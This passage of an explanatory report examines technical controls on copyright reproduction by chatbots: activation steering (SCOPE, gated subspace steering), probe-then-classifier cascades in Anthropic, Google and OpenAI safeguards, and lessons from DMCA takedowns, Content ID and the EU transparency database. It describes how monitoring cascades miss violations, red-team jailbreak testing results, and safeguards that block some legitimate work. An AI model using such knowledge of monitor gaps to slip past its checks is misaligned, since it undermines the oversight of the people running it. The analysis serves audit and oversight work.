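SCOPE had the highest average in every row, three to eight points above its best competitor. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Gemma's accuracy was 66.7% with SCOPE and 67.3% without it.

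### Why a win rate is not an infringement rate

The win rate is the probability that a method's output is less similar to the original than a randomly chosen competing method's output, when the text and the similarity measure are also chosen at random. It doesn't measure how much less similar the output is. If an unmodified model reproduces 80% of every article and a control reduces this to 79%, the control wins every comparison with the unmodified model, even though most of each article is still reproduced.

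SCOPE's 71.7% is a win rate against other methods, so it doesn't mean that SCOPE prevented 71.7% of infringements or that the other 28.3% of replies infringed. It also depends on which methods were compared, and these included the unmodified model and one given only an instruction not to copy. Without these weak methods, the others' win rates would have been lower.

A publisher cannot tell from an average whether its own song is safe, because the model could reproduce that song word for word even if SCOPE outperforms other methods on most texts. SCOPE has no entries for individual works, so the publisher cannot look the song up. For exact copying, SCOPE's lead over MemFree is also less clear than the averages suggest. On Llama-3, MemFree did slightly better at avoiding near-duplicates of news (70.6% to 68.6%) and matched SCOPE on the number of edits for books.

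The small loss on MMLU is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the general texts in the first step were MMLU questions. SCOPE therefore tends to select features that activate little on exam questions, so switching them off does little damage to the answers. Summaries of new books are a fairer test. Their quality didn't change on Gemma, but on Llama-3 the score fell from 25.4 to 23.5.

### What the suppressed features stand for

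The three top-scoring features on the book task are labeled "dialogue and interactions between characters", "transitional phrases" and "elements of societal roles within historical contexts". None of these labels relates to copyright, and all three fit a novel from 1890 as well as one from 2020.

The choice of texts may explain these features. Exam questions contain little dialogue, so a method that compares them with books will pick out dialogue whether or not it matters for copying. The benchmark also used public texts as stand-ins for copyrighted works.

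Zhang and colleagues anticipate the objection that their features only capture the kind of text. They reply that the models could still summarize new books and answer questions about new articles. They also doubled the features instead of setting them to zero, and the win rate on books fell from 8.7% to 4.1%. This is decent evidence that the features affect how closely a continuation follows the original, but not that they are specific to copying, because a model that writes more dialogue will also produce something more like a novel. Summaries need hardly any dialogue, so the summary and question tests would miss damage to the model's ability to write an original short story.

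A language model wrote the feature labels from the passages on which each feature was most active, and the SCOPE paper calls them approximations. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) labelled its features in a similar way. Such a label describes when a feature is active, which may not match its effect on the output. The feature for historical social roles makes the word "aristocratic" more likely, but also the programming terms "clientY" and "InjectAttribute". An auditor who reads only the label would not expect SCOPE to affect code.

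Suppressing more features lowers the model's general accuracy further. On Llama-3 with books, suppressing 2,000 features instead of 1,000 raised the win rate only from 68.5% to 72.5%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.1% to 57.9%.

### How much copying steering prevents, and at what cost

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, report what SCOPE's win rates leave out, namely how often a model still reproduces a text exactly. Their method, Gated Subspace Steering, uses a probe to decide where to steer. In its basic form, it replaces h with

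h′ = h − β(u·h)v

but only where the size of u·h exceeds a threshold. Here u is the probe's direction, v is the steering direction and β sets the strength.

The researchers find the directions by comparing the model with a reference model that was trained less often on the texts in question. If a sentence gives somebody's phone number, both models predict the word "is" after "phone number", but only the model that has memorized the sentence predicts the right digits. The method learns its directions from tokens where the two models' predictions differ in this way.

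On the open model Pythia-6.9B, exact reproduction of the test sequences fell from 89.3% to 7.0%. That is a large effect, and publishers can use this figure, unlike a win rate. But the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by about 50%. On a smaller Pythia model, reproduction fell from 52.9% to 6.9% and perplexity rose by 30%.

Some results on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, were much worse. The researchers had trained it further on healthcare texts until it reproduced 91% of them. Steering cut this to 3%, but perplexity rose from 1.1 to 20.9. A more cautious version, which waits for two suspicious tokens in a row before steering, kept perplexity to 1.8 but left reproduction at 60%.

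Steering also worked much less well on text that was repeated more often in the training data. It reduced Qwen's reproduction of personal records from 77% to 1% when the records had appeared three times in training, but only from 100% to 84% when they had appeared eight times. Famous song lyrics appear on many websites, so the songs that publishers care most about may be among the hardest to suppress this way.

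*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) describes the damage a user would see, which perplexity doesn't show. The study steered 13 open models while they summarized conversations, news and scientific papers. Moderate steering changed the sentiment or topic of the summaries fairly well. Strong steering first made the models invent facts that suited the steering direction, then repeat the same words over and over. Quality fell less in larger models. Asking for the desired tone in the prompt hardly affected quality, and in larger models it worked about as well as steering.

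A copyright control may have different side effects, because it pushes replies away from a property, while these experiments pushed summaries towards one. Still, a news service would be worse off if a control replaced copied sentences with invented facts. A record of blocked replies would not reveal the invented facts, because the user receives a fluent answer and nobody is alerted.

The usual remedy is selective steering, which can vary in strength as well as being on or off. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier at each layer and use its score, between 0 and 1, to set how strongly to steer each token, so a token that scores 0.1 gets a tenth of the full change. When they added this to existing methods, the models became less toxic for the same loss of usefulness.

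Selective steering depends on an accurate probe, though. If the probe responds to verse in general, the system will also degrade original poems, with no obvious sign.

### Who can use these controls, and who does

Companies that rent their model mostly cannot use these methods, or any other activation control. A company that runs its own model could train an autoencoder for SCOPE. Zhang and colleagues say that SCOPE is limited to open models with published autoencoders, but that limit applies to outside researchers. Calibrating Gated Subspace Steering also requires a suitable reference model and a way to calculate how changing an activation would affect the output.

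A publisher that wanted to inspect such a control would face the same barrier as with a filter, and would learn less if it gained access. If it asked which songs a SCOPE-like control covers, the company could only provide a list of 1,000 feature numbers and their approximate labels.

Probes are already used in deployed models. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* calls them a "practical and deployed component" of the safety measures around leading models, and Google and Anthropic have both described theirs, which target dangerous misuse, not copyright. There is much less public evidence that steering is used in deployed models. SCOPE and Gated Subspace Steering are experiments on open models. Apple co-wrote the work on dynamically scaled steering, but that doesn't prove its products use the method. If a company answers a publisher's complaint by saying it has "adjusted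 the model internally", the publisher should therefore ask whether that means a probe, steering or further training, and how often the model reproduced the publisher's songs exactly before and after the change.

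## The case for combining both

A company can combine the two kinds of control. It can run a probe on every exchange, because a probe takes almost no extra compute, and run a text classifier only on exchanges with high probe scores. Anthropic and OpenAI both guard leading models this way, and Google has tested a similar arrangement for Gemini. On this view, an audit has to cover the probe and the classifier together, because neither alone determines what reaches the user.

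### Costs and errors in a cascade

Such a chain is called a *cascade*. Suppose the company that received the publisher's letter builds one for song lyrics:

1. While the model writes a reply, a probe scores the activations.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the user gets the reply with no further check.
3. If the score is higher, the software holds the reply back and sends it, with the prompt, to a text classifier.
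4. The classifier clears the reply or blocks it.

The average cost per reply is

c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ the cost of the second, and p the share of replies that go on to the second. If the classifier costs 1 unit, the probe costs practically nothing and 5% of replies go on, the average is 0.05 units, a twentieth of the cost of classifying everything.

The effect on errors is less simple. Suppose there are again a million replies, 100 of which contain protected lyrics. The probe flags 90 of those 100 and 5% of the harmless replies. Of the replies it receives, the classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

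| Arrangement | Violations caught | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on every reply | 90 | 9,999 |
| Probe, then classifier | 81 | about 500 |

The cascade misses 19 of 100 violations. Ten never reach the classifier, and the classifier clears the other nine. An auditor who tested only the classifier would report a detection rate of 90%, but the rate for the whole cascade is 81%. A better classifier can't catch the ten violations that never reach it, so designers usually set the first threshold low. The extra false alarms at that stage only lead to a second check.

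The figure of 81 assumes that the two stages err independently. If they miss the same ten songs, the cascade catches 90, and if they miss entirely different songs, it catches 80. The range is much wider for harmless replies. The cascade could block none of them, or all 9,999 that the classifier gets wrong if the probe flags those too (original poems, say). The cascade's error rate therefore has to be measured directly, because it can't be worked out from the separate error rates of each stage.

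### Anthropic's production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic developed a cascade for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its previous system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies, but the reply classifier missed some harmful replies that made sense only together with the prompt. The researchers replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing. This more than halved the rate of serious failures but used 50% more compute.

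They then put a smaller text classifier in front, which used about a third as much compute as the main one and sent roughly 10% of traffic on to the second stage. By the formula above, the total is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Further savings had to come mainly from there, so the researchers replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

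In the production version, the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic. This reduces compute from 0.43 units to about 0.055, consistent with the eightfold reduction the paper reports for this step. The reduction is about fortyfold compared with the exchange classifier.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
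| Previous system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent over 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to attack the final version. They found one serious failure, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nobody got all eight answers at that level of detail.

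The evidence for the savings is strong, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it is inferred from that single failure. Even if the final system were no more robust than the cascade of two text classifiers, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one failure in that many attempts.

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system records its decisions without enforcing them. This rate is much lower than the 0.38% of Anthropic's 2025 prototype, but slightly higher than the rates of two of the simpler systems in the table. About one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe sent on ended in a refusal.

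Cost isn't the only reason for combining the two. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a text classifier than the scores of two text classifiers agreed with each other. A probe and a text classifier seem to make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than averaging those of two text classifiers. The production system therefore doesn't leave the final decision to the classifier. It computes

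z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where each z is a score before any squeezing into the range from 0 to 1.

### Google's probes for very long prompts

Before a probe could serve as a first stage, Kramár and colleagues needed one that could train on short prompts and still work on long ones. Gemini accepts prompts of around a million tokens, but training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Simple averaging across tokens fails on long prompts because it dilutes a short harmful request. An *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better and missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

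The *MultiMax* design scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token instead of an average, so harmless tokens no longer dilute the score of a harmful one. But a long text also offers many more chances for one harmless token to score high. One version missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The design selected for further tests uses the highest weighted average over any ten-token window. It missed few attacks and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

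For an overall comparison they used the weighted error described earlier, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most:

| Monitor | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions to classify the prompt | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same instructions | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 6.18% |

The selected probe performs almost as well as the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but the weighting hides some large differences. The probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks. When the harmful purpose emerged over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%.

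The cascade in this study lets a prompt through if its probe score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper one, and leaves the cases in between to Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either monitor alone. Even a cascade at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost did better than Flash. Beyond a certain point, sending Flash more prompts made the results worse. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy could be noise, but the saving is too large to be noise. The study covers only prompts, so its results don't measure how well such a cascade would catch lyrics in a reply.

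### A probe on a second model

The line between internal and external controls isn't always clear. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector of personal data that the Japanese technology company Rakuten uses for its AI agents. The aim is to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages before any further processing. The detector reads activations, but from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs alongside the model that answers the user. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, calls this small model a "sidecar".

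The system passes each message through Llama and turns the activations at one layer into the features of a sparse autoencoder. A classifier then decides whether each token belongs to one of the four kinds of personal data. The researchers trained it only on invented examples, to keep real users' data out of the training set. It scored 96% on F1, which combines the share of personal data found with the share of alarms that are correct, compared with 51% when they simply asked Llama to find the personal data. The detector was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than larger language models with comparable results.

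These comparisons leave out the strongest competitor, a small text classifier that the researchers had trained for the same task. It did as well as the detector at finding the exact boundaries of personal data, and better when a partial match was enough. Goodfire's main argument for probes is that a company can add new ones cheaply without affecting existing ones.

For an auditor, Rakuten's detector is much more like an output filter than like Google's or Anthropic's probes. Anyone with the detector's files and a copy of Llama can rerun it on saved text without the company's main model. A company that rents its main model could use the same design to detect lyrics, but it would lose one advantage of an internal control, because a second model's activations can't show what the main model is about to write. So when a company says it uses a probe, the auditor should ask which model the probe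 reads.

### What system cards from 2026 disclose

Companies release models with *system cards*, which describe the models' tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new activation classifiers for two of the three models in that family, Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it or resume. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model.

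OpenAI also scans all conversations in two steps. Fast classifiers first look for biology or cybersecurity as a topic, and a model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard then judges whatever they flag. Sol and Terra have two kinds of topic classifier, one based on activations, and a message goes to the second step if any of them flags it. Unlike in a simple cascade, a harmful message escapes the first step only if every classifier misses it. If two classifiers each missed 10% of harmful messages independently, only 1% would escape both, though false alarms would increase. The third model, Luna, has no activation classifiers, so an auditor must know which model wrote a reply to determine which controls it passed.

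OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same design. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic also still uses cascades. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a probe in Claude Opus 5 screens all traffic for cyber misuse and sends flagged conversations to a language-model classifier.

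In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a planned safeguard that would have made Claude less useful for developing advanced language models by modifying some requests and steering the model without telling the user. He quotes an estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After heavy criticism that nobody outside the company could have noticed the steering, Anthropic changed the plan within 48 hours. It confirmed in a change log added to its system card that flagged requests now go to an Opus model instead, and said that users would see this every time. This is rare public evidence of a company planning to use steering in a commercial product.

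### Finding the layer that failed

Combining controls makes failures harder to trace. If lyrics reach a user, the probe's score may have been too low, the classifier may have cleared the reply, or the software may never have sent the reply to the classifier. These failures need different fixes, since a new probe would not close a gap in the classifier's policy.

Google's experimental cascade at least has one component making each decision. In Anthropic's system the blame can be shared. Suppose the system blocks a reply when z is above zero, and a reply with lyrics gets 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. Then

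z = 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25

and the lyrics go through. The probe alone would have blocked them. So would the combined system with weights of 0.65 and 0.35, which give 0.25. The fault could lie with the classifier or with the people who chose the weights.

A combined system also lets a company talk about its "guardrails" without specifying any of them. In its explanation of the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists in detail what they should block and says that they also block some harmless requests as a "safety margin", but doesn't say whether they read activations or text. OpenAI describes its design more fully. It reports that the GPT-5.6 system as a whole flagged 94.8% of the harmful biology cases in a deliberately difficult test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. It gives separate figures for prompts and replies but not for each stage, so readers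 can't tell at which stage the other 19.4% of cybersecurity cases got through.

Defenders of combined systems reply that the company can settle this by recording each stage's score, its threshold, and whether the next stage ran. This seems practical, because the information exists when the system makes its decision and the company can save it. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5.6 immediate feedback on the classifiers' labels, and gave outside testers of GPT-6 Astra feedback on blocking decisions at different stages. In the lyrics example, the two scores and the weights would be enough to reconstruct what happened.

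Records help much less in finding violations that the first stage missed, because each one is recorded only as a low score among many others. In the cascade for lyrics, about 950,000 replies never reach the classifier, and ten of them contain lyrics. If the company ran the classifier on a random 10,000 of those replies, it would most likely find none of the ten. It would learn more by running replies known to contain lyrics through the whole chain and recording where each one stops.

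## What takedown notices and upload filters have shown

Websites have removed material posted by users at copyright owners' request since the 1990s, and YouTube has run an automatic copyright filter since 2007. Outsiders have had time to measure how often these systems make mistakes, but there is much less evidence about the mistakes of copyright controls on chatbots. The evidence from websites is most relevant to output filters, which, like upload filters, compare material with a list of known works.

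### How a takedown works under section 512

A website that lets users upload files may have to pay damages when those files infringe copyright. Section 512 of the US copyright statute, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), offers such sites a *safe harbour*, which means they owe no money for their users' infringements if they meet certain conditions, including acting on complaints. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* points out that a site is free to ignore a complaint but then risks losing this protection.

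Suppose a user uploads a video that shows all the lyrics of the publisher's song. Under the statute, which is reprinted in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the procedure has five steps:

1. The publisher sends a signed notice to the agent whom the site has named for this purpose. The notice has to identify the song and the video, with enough information for the site to find the video (usually a web address). It also gives contact details and states that the information is accurate and that the publisher believes in good faith that nobody authorized the use.
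2. The site removes the video or disables access to it "expeditiously". The statute sets no number of days.
3. The site promptly tells the uploader.
4. The uploader can send a counter-notice, which states a good-faith belief that the site removed the video through mistake or misidentification. The uploader has to give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
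5. The site sends the publisher a copy and restores the video 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the publisher first reports that it has sued the uploader.

The site must also have, and reasonably carry out, a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice owes damages and legal fees to the people it harms.

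The risks in this procedure are uneven, and removal is the safer choice for everyone but the uploader. The publisher swears under penalty of perjury only that it is authorised to act for the owner of the right, while the uploader has to swear that they believe the removal was a mistake. The uploader can't sue the site for removing the video if the site acted in good faith and follows the counter-notice steps, but the site can lose its safe harbour if it leaves the video up.

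The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains that a site doesn't have to search for infringing videos. If a publisher reports a video containing its lyrics and another user uploads the same lyrics the next day, the publisher has to find and report that copy too.

### How often notices are wrong

The most detailed study of takedown notices is ten years old and covers requests from 2013. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) randomly sampled more than 1,800 of the 108,331,663 requests that companies had passed to a public archive over six months. They and a team of law students checked each sampled request by hand. All the requests in the sample appeared to come from automated systems.

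One request in 25 pointed to material that clearly wasn't the work it named. Scaled up to the whole set, that is about 4.5 million requests (between 3.5 and 5.5 million, allowing for sampling error). In total, 28.4% of requests raised some question about their validity. Many of these didn't identify the work or the material clearly enough, and about one request in 14 raised the possibility of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unauthorized copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching. A court might well side with the sender on many of the questionable requests, so the 28.4% is not an error rate. The one-in-25 figure is much firmer, because anyone can see that a link leads to the wrong film without making a legal judgement.

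Requests sent by people were no more reliable than those sent by software. In a second sample, of more than 1,700 requests to Google Image Search, most senders were individuals and small businesses, and 70.2% of requests raised questions. One person had sent over half of them, all on grounds that copyright doesn't cover. Without that person's requests, the figure was 36.8%. An earlier study by Urban and Quilter had found serious questions about the underlying claim in 31% of 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, when people still wrote most notices individually. The studies may not have judged requests in the same way, but automation seems to have multiplied the number of doubtful requests without greatly changing their share.

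Counter-notices did little to correct these errors. Urban and colleagues found no use of them in either sample, and the companies they interviewed called the procedure impractical. Their interviews, with nearly three dozen companies and senders of notices, also showed that most sites received few notices and had staff read them. Others received so many that they processed them automatically, and some had gone further than the law required by adding filters or letting trusted rights holders remove material directly. When a site filters voluntarily, its terms of service determine what an uploader can do about a mistake. Much the same would be true for users of a chatbot if its company added a filter voluntarily.

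According to the news site TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, up from about 250,000 a year fifteen years earlier. Many of the addresses in these requests had never been in Google's index, so there was nothing to remove. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of infringement, much as the number of times an output filter triggers is a poor measure of how often a model produces prohibited output.

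The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a May 2020 report on section 512 that the system had moved away from the balance Congress intended, to the disadvantage of rights holders. The Office was mainly concerned with infringement that notices fail to stop, while Urban and colleagues were more worried about lawful material that notices remove. Both problems can exist in the same system, so a company that measures only one of them will make its system look better than it is.

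### The Lumen archive

Urban and colleagues used Lumen, an archive that began collecting takedown notices in 2002 under the name Chilling Effects. Researchers can see who sent each notice, which work it concerned and which web addresses the sender wanted removed. If a page still exists at its address, they can open it and judge whether the complaint was right.

Companies contribute to Lumen voluntarily, and few do so regularly. Google had received 99.4% of the notices in the 2013 set and Twitter another 0.3%, so the error rates apply to requests to Google's search engine and are weak evidence about other services. Section 512 doesn't require anyone to publish notices. Urban and colleagues recommended that the law require senders to file notices and counter-notices in a central, searchable repository.

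### How Content ID works

With YouTube's Content ID, rights holders do not have to send a separate notice about every video. A rights holder uploads *reference files*, which are recordings of its works. The software turns each into a *fingerprint*, a compact description of the sound or picture that stays nearly the same if someone changes the file format or quality. It then compares the fingerprint of every new upload with those of the reference files. When it finds a match, it issues a *claim* and takes the action the rights holder chose in advance: block the video, collect statistics on its viewers, or leave it up and send the advertising revenue to the rights holder.

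When an uploader disputes a claim, the claimant has 30 days to release it, uphold it or request the video's removal, and the claim expires if the claimant does nothing, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. An uploader who loses the dispute can appeal. A claimant who still objects has to file a formal takedown request, and the dispute then follows section 512.

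The latest figures cover 2025 and appear in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*:

| Content ID in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Share of all copyright actions on YouTube | 99.48% |
| Rights holders with access | 7,626 |
| Rights holders who used it | 4,454 |
| Claims where the rights holder took the revenue | over 90% |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
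| Disputes resolved for the uploader | 67.42% |
| Appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
| Claims that reached the last stage before court | 10,698 |

Nearly all Content ID claims on YouTube are automated. In 2024, rights holders made about 0.31% of claims by hand, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders disputed these roughly 6.9 million manual claims at about twice the rate of automated ones (1.13% compared with 0.54%).

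### Why few disputes don't prove few errors

Even if uploaders contest only one claim in 200, the other 199 weren't necessarily correct. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube’s Transparency Report (July 2023 – December 2023)* roughly equates uncontested claims with correct ones in an earlier set of figures. It finds that the figures don't bear out fears of over-blocking, although it adds that even the most advanced automatic detection can't fully protect users' rights.

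The conclusion depends on how many people dispute a wrong claim. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, or 0.35% of all claims. Suppose for the moment that every one of those claims was wrong, and let u be the share of wrongly claimed uploaders who dispute and win. The true error rate is then

0.35% / u

If half of the uploaders who receive wrong claims dispute them and win, 0.7% of claims are wrong. If a tenth do, it is 3.5%, and if only one in a hundred does, it is 35%. YouTube's figures are compatible with all three, because they don't include the share of wrongly claimed uploaders who dispute and win. The 0.35% of claims that YouTube reports as disputed and won by uploaders is also uncertain, since YouTube counts an expired claim as a win for the uploader, and some claimants may let a valid claim expire because it isn't worth their time.

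There are good reasons to think u is low. The digital-rights organization EFF argues that creators feel pressure not to dispute claims and fear losing their channels if they do. Many uploaders also have little to gain from a dispute, because most claims only redirect advertising revenue, and a video of a school concert, for example, earns almost nothing.

People object more when they have more at stake. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's ordinary web form, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID claims, probably in part because removal is worse for them than losing revenue. But anyone can use the form, and YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the requests made through it to be likely false claims of ownership, so the higher dispute rate may also partly reflect a higher error rate.

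Losing a dispute does not prove that the claim was right, either. IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026) covers a case from autumn 2026 in which the company Media Nov Records had YouTube remove the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain. YouTube put a strike on Shokin's channel and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Media Nov withdrew the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. It said it did so because the video had received no views, but the video had 125,000. Statistics on dispute outcomes would still count both appeals in the claimant's favour.

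A better way to find the error rate is to upload material whose copyright status is known. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, did this with several thousand private videos. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged.

The share of YouTube's claims that are wrong depends on how many uploads contain protected music, and it can be far below 45%. Suppose that of 10,000 uploads with music, 9,500 contain protected music and 500 contain music that anyone may use. At the rates in the experiment, Content ID would correctly flag 5,225 of the first group and wrongly flag 225 of the second, so only about 4% of its claims would be wrong. The share would be much higher on a channel devoted to old music, so the system can work very badly for some people even if its overall error rate is low.

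Bechtold and colleagues describe the matching technology as advanced and mostly blame the rules around it. They attribute the wrong flags to "copyright trolls", who claim works that aren't theirs. The missed recordings came disproportionately from independent labels, which use Content ID less effectively than the major labels do. The system also failed to account for regional differences in copyright protection. Testing whether the software can recognize a tune would not reveal any of these faults.

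### Europe's public database of decisions

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give that user a *statement of reasons*. Article 24(5) also requires the platform to submit the statement, without undue delay, to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary compared with earlier transparency reports and audits, which gave only totals over six months or more and revealed little about individual decisions.

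The database opened on September 25, 2023. Each entry covers one action. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), it records, among other things, the type of content, whether the platform considered it illegal or only against its own rules, what the platform did, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' transparency reports. It found "striking differences, inadequacies, and inconsistencies", especially for X, and questioned the reliability of data that platforms report about themselves.

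For example, X's transparency reports indicated some automated moderation, but its database entries included none. The review *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found a similar discrepancy for Facebook and Instagram, which reported extensive use of fully automated decisions in one source and none in the other. The platforms may have defined "automated" differently in each. Even so, whether a person took part in a decision is about the simplest fact a record of it could contain.

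Explanations are harder to standardize. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) applied ten questions about what a decision record should preserve, first to the database's format and then to 25 real statements, one per platform. The format got full marks on one question because it has a field for explaining why the content falls under the stated ground. But the field is free text, so a platform can fill it with the same stock sentence millions of times. The study didn't examine the statements that platforms sent to users, so an entry with little detail doesn't prove that the user's explanation had equally little.

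Platforms have to keep personal data out of the database, and its entries describe the content without reproducing it. An outsider can count decisions and find contradictions, but usually can't tell whether a particular decision was right. Lumen, by contrast, covers few companies, but its notices lead to the disputed page. For the publisher, a small archive with the actual lyrics and replies would be more useful than a complete log of blocked replies with "copyright" in every row. The DSA also provides for audits and researchers' access to data, which can provide some of the missing detail.

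### Where a chatbot differs from a host

The part of section 512 for hosts covers "storage at the direction of a user". Courts would have to decide whether it could protect a company against claims over generated text, but the takedown procedure is poorly suited to chatbots.

A takedown notice gives the location of the material, such as the URL of a video that uses a publisher's song. Anyone who opens that URL sees what the publisher saw. A chatbot's reply has no public URL unless the user publishes the conversation. The publisher can send the chatbot's operator a prompt and a screenshot, but deleting that reply from the operator's servers would not stop the model from generating the lyrics again for other users, perhaps with one line missing or two verses swapped.

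The Copyright Office tells rights holders that material may seem to return after a takedown because they are seeing a different copy. Every chatbot reply is a different copy, so a complaint is useful only if it changes future replies. That makes it closer to a request for staydown, which keeps material from reappearing, than for takedown.

In a dispute over a video, both sides and the court can examine the file. They can examine a chatbot's reply only if someone saved it, because running the model again may produce a different one.

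There may be no one to send a counter-notice either. An uploader chose the video, may have a licence for it and usually wants it back, whereas a chatbot's user has only asked a question and doesn't know what the model would have written. A critic who wanted to quote one verse might complain about a refusal, but has no file for the company to restore and no previous location to put on the counter-notice. The DSA's statement of reasons has a similar limit, since it is for users whose own content a platform restricts, and the model wrote the blocked reply.

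Some parts of a chatbot service resemble a web host. If a user uploads a songbook to a shared folder or publishes a conversation at a web address, there is a file, a location and a person to notify, so ordinary notice and takedown could work.

### Lessons for filters, probes and steering

The evidence from Content ID is most useful for filters that match replies against a list. Engineers should put as much effort into checking who submitted a song as into testing whether the filter recognizes it when the wording changes slightly. In TorrentFreak's *Fewer Rightsholders Use YouTube Content ID But They Flag More Content* (2022), YouTube warns that a single invalid reference file can affect thousands of videos. A false entry in a chatbot's list would apply to every user who asks for the song. Any company that accepts owners' requests to add their texts, as Microsoft does, needs a way to check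 ownership and expiry dates.

If someone had falsely registered the words of "Bre Petrunko" with such a filter, the chatbot would have refused to print a 19th-century folk song for anyone, and Shokin might never have heard about it. But once the company discovered the mistake, it could delete the entry and know exactly which text it had unblocked.

A probe or text classifier that detects recited lyrics in general has no separate entry for each song, so one false claim of ownership does less harm. It would also treat unknown songwriters and major publishers more equally, provided it works on songs outside its training data. But it can't identify the song behind a decision. A company could tell the user that the system had automatically blocked the reply on copyright grounds with a score of 0.93, which would fill in most of the fields in a DSA-style entry, but a critic disputing the block still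 wouldn't know which song was at issue. If the company had trained the control on wrongly claimed songs, it couldn't simply remove them from the weights and would probably have to retrain it.

Steering gives the user no sign that it has altered a reply, so u in the formula above falls to nearly zero. A company could then report almost no disputes whether its steering was accurate or ruined every poem it altered. Complaints are useful for finding individual mistakes, but a low number of them should not count in favor of any kind of control, least of all steering.

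The method of *Out of Tune?* carries over much better because it doesn't depend on users' complaints or access to the model. A tester can ask a chatbot for songs whose copyright status is known, then count the protected lyrics it prints and the free ones it withholds. Content ID's record suggests including songs from independent songwriters, songs that have never been under copyright, and songs that are protected in one country but free in another.

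## What regulators and outside auditors can inspect

An outsider can test the finished product by asking a chatbot for songs whose copyright status is known, but this does not test the control behind it. Testing the control requires something from the company, and what to ask for depends on where the control is.

An outsider may be able to audit a control without understanding how it works. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against standards, whether or not anyone can explain its decisions. A neural filter with billions of weights can therefore be auditable if outsiders can run it. Activation rules are hard to audit if only the company can run them, even when people can read the rules, as they can with those of Rozenfeld and colleagues.

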